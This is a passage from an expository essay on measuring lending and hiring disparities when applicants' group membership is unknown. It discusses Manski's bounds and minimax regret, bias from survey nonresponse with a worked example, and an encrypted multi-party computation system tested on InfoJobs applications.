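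If measurement were impossible, the minimax-regret rule would keep the model, with a regret of at most 25. If both costs scale in proportion to the number of applications, the lender could reduce the largest regret to about 14 by using the new model for about 45% of applications and the old one for the rest. This kind of diversification, which Manski discusses, may suit a choice between medical treatments better than a choice between lending rules. Applicants with identical files could receive different decisions, and a lender with a legal duty to avoid discrimination must meet it for every applicant.

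A lender that believed a point estimate would never pay for further measurement, because it would think there was nothing left to learn. It would keep the model if the estimate were 15 and replace it if the estimate were 42. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) makes this a central objection to acting as if uncertain estimates were true.

Simulations of monetary policy provide some evidence of the harm from treating estimates as the truth. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026), simulated policymakers who did this had a median regret almost eight times that of a Bayesian rule in one setting, and three times in another. The uncertainty in these simulations came from limited data, not from a failure of identification. For cases where identification fails, Kitagawa and Martinalli also derive a rule that uses a posterior for whatever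 can be learned from the data and guards against the worst case for everything else.

### Are ranges too wide to be useful?

Manski recalls that when he presented some of his first bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In the hiring study, He and colleagues recommend intervals when it isn't credible to assume that missing answers cause no bias, but warn that the intervals may be too wide to act on.

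Manski calls unwarranted precision "incredible certitude" and examines several defences of it. He finds little support in psychology for the defence that people can't cope with uncertainty, and points out that climate scientists work hard to quantify the uncertainty in their forecasts. This doesn't fully answer Hausman, since a compliance officer may be comfortable with uncertainty and still have a form with space for only one number. For official budget forecasts, Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure, with an agreed convention for choosing a point between them if the law requires one. Regulators could report disparities the same way.

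A shared convention can help people coordinate, but it doesn't ensure that a regulator ranks lenders correctly. Even if every lender uses BISG with the weighting estimator, the error can differ between lenders because it depends on how each one treats people with the same surname and address. A lender can therefore rank better than another while having a larger disparity.

A more troubling objection is that ranges let organisations avoid a finding of disparity. A lender could defend itself by pointing out that the range −15 to +55 includes zero. It could also widen a range on purpose, for example by leaving out the surnames that had narrowed it to between +5 and +55, so that it includes zero again. This objection is strong unless regulators specify the proxies in advance and treat an inconclusive range as a reason to collect data.

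A lender free to choose its estimator could also avoid an adverse finding by reporting a point estimate of 15 points, which passes the 80% rule. If its critics then published an estimate of 42, each side would be stating a different answer without qualification, which *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) calls "duelling certitudes". A single estimate can also lead readers to condemn or clear a lender wrongly. An estimate of 15 would show the wrong group as favoured if the true disparity were −15, and would understate a true disparity of 55 by 40 points.

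Finally, an assumption-free range includes absurd possibilities. In the worked decision, the largest loss from keeping the model comes entirely from the +55 case, in which the lender approves every member of group a. Critics are right that nobody should replace a model because of a scenario that nobody believes. The solution is to state an assumption that excludes the scenario and move one rung up the ladder. With a range of +15 to +42, the largest loss from keeping the model falls from 55 to about 42, and the largest regret falls from 25 to 12. If the auditor can't find an assumption that excludes the extreme case and that others would accept, that case may not be so absurd.

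### Asking people

A lender could ask applicants for the missing attribute where the law allows it, but many won't answer. Wang and colleagues report that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta, and that some job applicants hide their gender when applying in fields dominated by the opposite sex.

Refusals cause bias when they are related to the decision. Suppose the lender approved 85 of the 100 members of a and 60 of the 100 members of b, a disparity of 25 points, and asked everyone about their group afterwards. In each group, 80% of the approved applicants answered but only 40% of the refused ones did:

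| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and answered | 68 | 48 |
| Refused and answered | 6 | 16 |
| Approval rate among those who answered | 92% | 75% |

The gap among those who answered is 17 points, so the survey understates the disparity by about a third, even though both groups behaved in the same way. The lender can correct this by weighting, because it knows it approved 145 people, of whom 116 answered, and refused 55, of whom 22 answered. Counting each approved respondent 1.25 times and each refused respondent 2.5 times gives the correct gap of 25 points.

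The correction assumes that, among people with the same decision, the two groups are equally willing to answer. If only 20% of the refused members of b had answered, the weighted gap would be about 13 points. The census might reveal the problem in this case, because the weighted groups would have about 109 and 91 members instead of 100 each. But other patterns of nonresponse would not show up in the group sizes.

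Incomplete answers can still narrow the range a lot. In the table, 138 of the 200 applicants answered. If their answers are true and the census counts for each neighbourhood are right, there are only so many ways to divide the other 62 among the groups. The auditor doesn't have to assume anything about why those 62 refused. With the approvals split between the neighbourhoods as in the threshold row of the earlier table, the disparity must lie between +13 and +37 points, compared with −15 to +55 before anyone answered.

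### Computing a disparity that nobody can look up

People may be more willing to answer if the organisation judging them can't see their answers. European law gives another reason to keep the answers from that organisation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of hiring algorithms to monitor them after release, but its exception for using sensitive data to detect bias covers only development. Under data protection law, an employer generally can't rely on applicants' consent either, because they may feel unable to refuse.

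He and colleagues designed a system in which an independent third party asks candidates for the information only after they learn the outcome of their application. The system uses secure multi-party computation, a set of methods that let organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The third party converts each answer to a number, such as 2, adds a random number, such as 731, and sends the total, 733, to the employer. It keeps −731 and deletes the original answer. Neither party can work out the answer from its number alone. An encrypted calculation combines the two numbers and releases only group-level figures, such as the share of women who got an interview. Candidates who decline get a dummy value, so the employer can't tell who answered.

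The researchers tested the system at InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform, on 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024. The calculation took about 46 minutes, and in separate tests on artificial data the encrypted results matched unencrypted ones almost exactly. This shows that the computation is practical at scale. The test provides much less evidence about the missing answers, because no rejected applicant had to decide whether to tell an outside organisation their ethnicity. InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates could already enter on the platform.

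The encryption also doesn't correct bias from people refusing to answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that asking after the outcome may affect who answers, and leave the size of that effect to later research. Asking earlier might produce more balanced answers, but would give candidates more reason to fear that their answers could count against them. The system's margin of error for each rate covers only sampling error, so an employer would still need weights or bounds to account for the people who declined.

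Auditors can avoid asking people for the attribute by linking decisions to records that already contain it. But people with a matching record may differ from those without one, as may be the case for the taxpayers matched to North Carolina's voter file. If auditors can't get more complete records, encrypted computation might help by letting a lender and a statistical agency calculate a disparity from their separate files without exchanging them. This would require a common identifier, a legal basis for the calculation and an agency willing to take part.
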